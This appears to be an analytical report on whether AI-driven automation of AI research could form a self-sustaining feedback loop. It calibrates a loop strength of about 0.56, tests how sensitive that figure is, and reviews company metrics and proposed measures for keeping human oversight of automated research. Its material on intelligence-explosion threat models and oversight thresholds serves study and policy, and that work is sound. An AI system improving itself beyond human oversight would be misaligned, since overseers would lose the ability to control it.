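The return to research is the returns ratio, r, and Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1.

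They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that a one per cent gain in efficiency raises a model's score by 0.065 points, which they write as a response of 6.5.

They had almost no direct evidence for the remaining number, the extra research effort that comes from one more point on the index, so they calculated how large it would have to be. Multiplied by the other two numbers, 1 and 6.5, it gives more than one if it is above about 0.15. AI research therefore passes the threshold if each extra point brings at least 15 per cent more research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

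They then roughly estimated the real figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with Claude Code, its coding agent. At that time studies had not clearly shown that AI sped engineers up at all, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a survey in which its staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. The loop therefore falls short of the 15 per cent threshold.

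With these figures, a one per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points, which increases research effort by about 0.56 per cent, and that effort adds 0.56 per cent to efficiency. The loop strength is therefore 0.56, or 0.6 if calculated from the rounded figures of 9 and 15. The loop is strong but below the threshold. A one per cent improvement made by human researchers would eventually grow to 2.3 per cent in total.

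### Where each number comes from

The value of 1 for the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both rates to be threefold a year.

The estimate that efficiency triples each year dates from 2024 and covers only pretraining. Two estimates for the whole process of building a model are higher, at 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. All these estimates depend on training compute, and outsiders have had little reliable information about that since 2024.

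Research effort depends on staff, the compute that runs experiments, and the compute that runs AI researchers, called inference compute. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of these inputs, weighted by how much companies spend on each. This weighting assumes that a company seeking the most research for its money buys each input until the last dollar spent on any of them brings the same benefit. Increasing an input by 1 per cent then raises research effort by 1 per cent multiplied by that input's share of spending. If the company misjudges how useful the inputs are, the shares reflect its beliefs rather than the inputs' actual effects.

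Nobody outside the companies knows these shares, but the estimate doesn't depend much on them. Staff and chips have both grown roughly threefold a year, so any weighted average of the two growth rates is also about threefold. If staff had grown only twofold and made up a third of spending, while chips grew 3.3-fold, effort would still have grown 2.8-fold. But the data are indirect. The staff figures count all employees at the leading companies, not only researchers, and the chip figure covers the whole world's stock, not the chips that those companies use for experiments.

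The capability response of 6.5 is the slope of a line through many models' index scores plotted against the logarithm of their training compute, so doubling compute adds about 4.5 points. The calibration assumes that doubling efficiency adds the same amount, since both let a company train as if it had twice as many chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithms help mainly in large training runs, which makes this assumption doubtful. A company that improved its algorithms without buying more chips might gain fewer than 4.5 points from each doubling of efficiency.

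The effort response is the weakest of the three. It relies on people's guesses about their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The two halves of the estimate also describe different models. Anthropic published the survey with Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points run up to Opus 4.8. Making staff four times as productive also does not make research four times as fast, because research depends on experiments too.

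A second way to estimate the effort response doesn't need a survey. It treats AI labour as inference compute multiplied by a quality factor that rises with capability. The response is then the value of one extra index point, measured in extra inference compute, multiplied by inference's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues take from earlier work on the trade-off between training and inference that one point is worth roughly 15 to 30 per cent more compute. At 30 per cent, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. At 15 per cent, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. If inference takes a tenth of research spending, the loop strength is only 0.1 to 0.2.

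No company publishes that share. One clue is OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it was at most one per cent at the beginning of the year. It may still be small, but it would not stay small for long at that pace.

### How far the answer moves

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as in the calibration. All the loop strengths come from the three-part formula.

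| Change | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 |
| AI makes staff 1.4 times as productive | 0.14 |
| Staff are four times as productive, but their work is a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, as in small pretraining runs | 0.21 |
| Efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year | 0.64 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year and effort still threefold | 1.18 |
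| The gain per index point has risen steadily from zero | 1.13 |

The second and third rows use the range that technical workers gave in METR's survey. The fourth uses an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Most of these changes lower the figure, and two push it past one.

The tenfold row is the most favourable to take-off. If efficiency now grows tenfold a year while effort grows threefold, the return to research is about 2.1, and even a 9 per cent gain per point is enough. But that row combines a recent figure for efficiency with a figure for effort from the years before coding agents became common. Cunningham and colleagues pair the threefold growth in effort with threefold growth in efficiency from the same earlier period. Estimating the current return would also require a recent figure for effort.

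Effort has probably grown faster lately. With efficiency growing tenfold a year, effort growth above about 3.7-fold a year would bring the loop back below one. If inference compute has grown at the pace OpenAI reported and has averaged just 3 per cent of research spending, its growth alone would be enough.

Better AI also adds to research effort. The averaging formula counts staff and compute but leaves out how much more each of them can do. If the fourfold rise in productivity is real and took 16 months, it alone made research effort grow about 2.8-fold a year. Combined with the threefold growth in staff and compute, effort grew about 8.5-fold a year. Dividing the tenfold growth in efficiency by this growth in effort, both as logarithms, gives a return of about 1.1 and a loop strength of about 0.6. Anyone who uses the fourfold speed-up as evidence of a strong loop therefore also has to include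 it in the growth of effort, and the two effects largely cancel.

The tenfold figure also fits poorly with the response of 6.5. Together they imply that better algorithms alone raise the index by 15 points a year. Training compute has long grown four- to fivefold a year, which should add about 10 more, for a total of about 25. But Anthropic's models gained only 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8, or roughly 12 a year. If the tenfold rate is right, the response must be nearer 3 than 6.5, and the loop strength falls back to slightly under 0.6. If Anthropic's training compute did not grow at all in that time, which is hard to believe, the same calculation gives a loop strength of 0.95.

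Dividing the growth rates gives r exactly only when efficiency grows at a steady rate. If that rate is rising, the ratio understates r, because extra effort must be speeding up growth by more than harder ideas are slowing it. If efficiency growth had risen from threefold to tenfold over two years, with a fishing-out effect of 0.5, r would be about 1.4 instead of 1.1, and the loop strength would be about 0.8. But much of the difference between threefold and tenfold probably comes from counting more stages of model building, not from faster progress.

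The last row of the table is harder to dismiss. The 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, but the threshold depends on what the next point would add. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain per point began at zero in February 2025 and rose in a straight line, the latest point added about twice the average, which is just above the threshold.

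That calculation still applies the fourfold speed-up to all of research. If staff are only twice as productive, the latest point gives a loop strength of 0.56, the same as the published figure, and if their work is only a third of research effort, it gives 0.38. So the case for a loop below one depends less on the published 0.56 than on whether the fourfold speed-up is an overestimate. The case would be much weaker if a careful trial found that AI had made whole research projects four times as fast.

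The calibration also leaves out some loops, including one through inference. If AI finds ways to run models with less compute, the same chips supply more AI labour, which can work on both training and inference. Cunningham and colleagues show that the rule for two laboratories applies here too. With the training loop at 0.56, the pair passes the threshold if the product of the two cross effects is larger than 0.44 times the gap between the inference loop's own strength and one. They think the inference loop is weak today, because agents in METR's NanoGPT study found few further improvements after spending a few thousand dollars. The loops through revenue and chips would add more strength but take longer.

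### Estimates of what full automation would do

Estimates of the returns ratio, r, apply to a future in which AI does all the research on fixed compute, so they can't replace the calibration.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their ranges span one, with a lot of probability above it. They concluded that a software intelligence explosion is hard to rule out, but they also found serious problems with the data, which measure both research inputs and research results poorly. More data of the same kind would do little to narrow the ranges, so they argue for experiments.

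Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production* why the ranges are so wide. The growth equation has three unknown constants: the parallel-effort exponent λ, the fishing-out effect β and the productivity of researchers. Each successive pair of efficiency measurements gives one equation, so a modeller needs at least four measurements and a record of effort to determine all three. Many data series in AI have barely more than four measurements.

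The shortcut of dividing growth rates needs much less data. It works well when effort keeps rising and λ is large, but it can mislead when λ is small. In the extreme case, extra researchers only duplicate each other's work, so λ and r are both zero. Efficiency would still improve without them, but dividing its growth by the growth in staff would credit them with that progress.

Luck also makes the estimates less certain. Software efficiency often moves in jumps, and a model that assumes smooth random variation can give biased answers. Erdil and colleagues compare two ways of adding chance to the growth equation. In one, each unit of effort has its own luck, and in the other, everyone working at the same time shares the same luck. The two equations look almost alike, but the choice between them substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r. Because this choice could move r across the threshold,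 a reported value of r is incomplete without an explanation of how the model treats luck.

Eth and Davidson's 2025 estimates have the same weaknesses, but they agree with Erdil and colleagues that ideas get harder to find in software, so progress by a fixed team of human researchers would slow down. Whether the software loop could sustain itself then depends on whether λ is larger than β, and the data can't settle that. Forethought puts the odds that it could at about 50 per cent, which seems a fair summary of this evidence.

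### What the companies measure

AI companies' own figures mostly measure how much work AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

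That is fast growth, but it does not measure loop strength. If "leads" meant "causes" and research progressed at a steady rate, the multiplication factor m would be 0.26, because earlier events cause a share m of the events in a steady chain. But people still chose the goals of the work that Claude led, and Claude also helped with the rest. The share of work that Claude leads could also reach 100 per cent without any acceleration, if AI only replaced researchers and worked at the same speed.

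In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam interprets the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

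Tests of research skill show a clearer rise. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of AI research decisions made by Claude and by human researchers. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, while Claude models released in 2025 did better half the time. Models also generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they still do badly on complex debugging. This evidence supports the view that the effort response is rising, but we can't put a number on it because no one has measured how much faster a laboratory moves when its AI makes better decisions.

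Forecasts are also hard to compare with the threshold. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave 8 per cent. Faster growth in outside inputs could cause that speed-up even if the feedback loop were weak. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor unaided would exist by the end of 2028. A laboratory could have such a system and still see progress slow if each successor was harder to improve than the last.

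Better data are within reach. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, many of which concern whether people can still oversee the research. Several would fill the gaps in the calibration:

- The number of researchers and their seniority would replace the count of all employees.
- The distribution of compute across activities would show how much goes to experiments and how much to running AI researchers.
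- The proportion of research spending that goes on compute would help give the weights for averaging the inputs.
- The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, for both training and running models, would give the growth of efficiency.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect sensitive data, such as the distribution of compute, in confidence, and perhaps publish only industry totals. Those totals would be enough to better calibrate a chain-reaction model of the whole field, but not one of a single company.

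*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both report measures of automation, such as staff productivity, but neither has proposed a value at which the measures would trigger limits on the work. Chan and colleagues don't set a clear threshold either. The 15 per cent figure could serve as a starting point, since a company could test for it each time it released a model to its own staff.

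### Checking a claim that the threshold has passed

A claim of this kind may come from a company, a critic or a newspaper. Five questions show whether it has any content.

- What does the claim count? The share of work that AI leads, the amount of code it writes and the length of the tasks it completes are all different from a percentage gain in efficiency. "Recursive self-improvement" is no help, because Ord uses the term even when people do almost all the work and the gains fizzle out, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* keeps it for a fully automated process. A laboratory with a loop strength of 0.1 could truthfully announce the first kind.
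- Which loop does it mean? One company's loop can be below the threshold while the whole field is above it. The claim should also say whether it includes cheaper inference, chip design and spending from new revenue, and whether the capability that accelerates is useful outside AI research.
- Which inputs stayed fixed? Staff, experimental compute, inference compute and training compute have all been growing. If the claimant can't say how fast each one grew, the acceleration may have come from them.
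- Which interval applies? The generation interval sets how fast any growth would be, but the period of the measurement matters too. An average since February 2025 can be below the threshold while the gain from the latest model is above it, and a single good month may reflect one lucky idea.
- What measurement would prove the claim wrong? The two quantities that Burtsev wants measured, the gain from better AI and the rate of hardening, could do it, but a flat or steep line on a benchmark chart could not.

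The growth equation shows roughly what a refutation would look like. Suppose efficiency is growing threefold a year, λ and β are both 0.6, and a company then stops adding staff and compute. After two years, growth would fall to about twofold a year if the loop strength is 0.56, or rise to more than fourfold if it is 1.2.

No company is likely to stop adding staff and compute for two years to find out. But companies could publish the growth of their inputs next to the growth of their efficiency, measured the same way each year, so that outsiders could work out how much of the efficiency growth came from the inputs. The randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues want, in which only some research teams get a new model, would be quicker. If the new model scored one point higher on the index and the teams using it got only 5 per cent more research done, a company could claim to have passed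 the threshold only if the return to research, or the response of capability to efficiency, were about three times as high as the calibration assumes.
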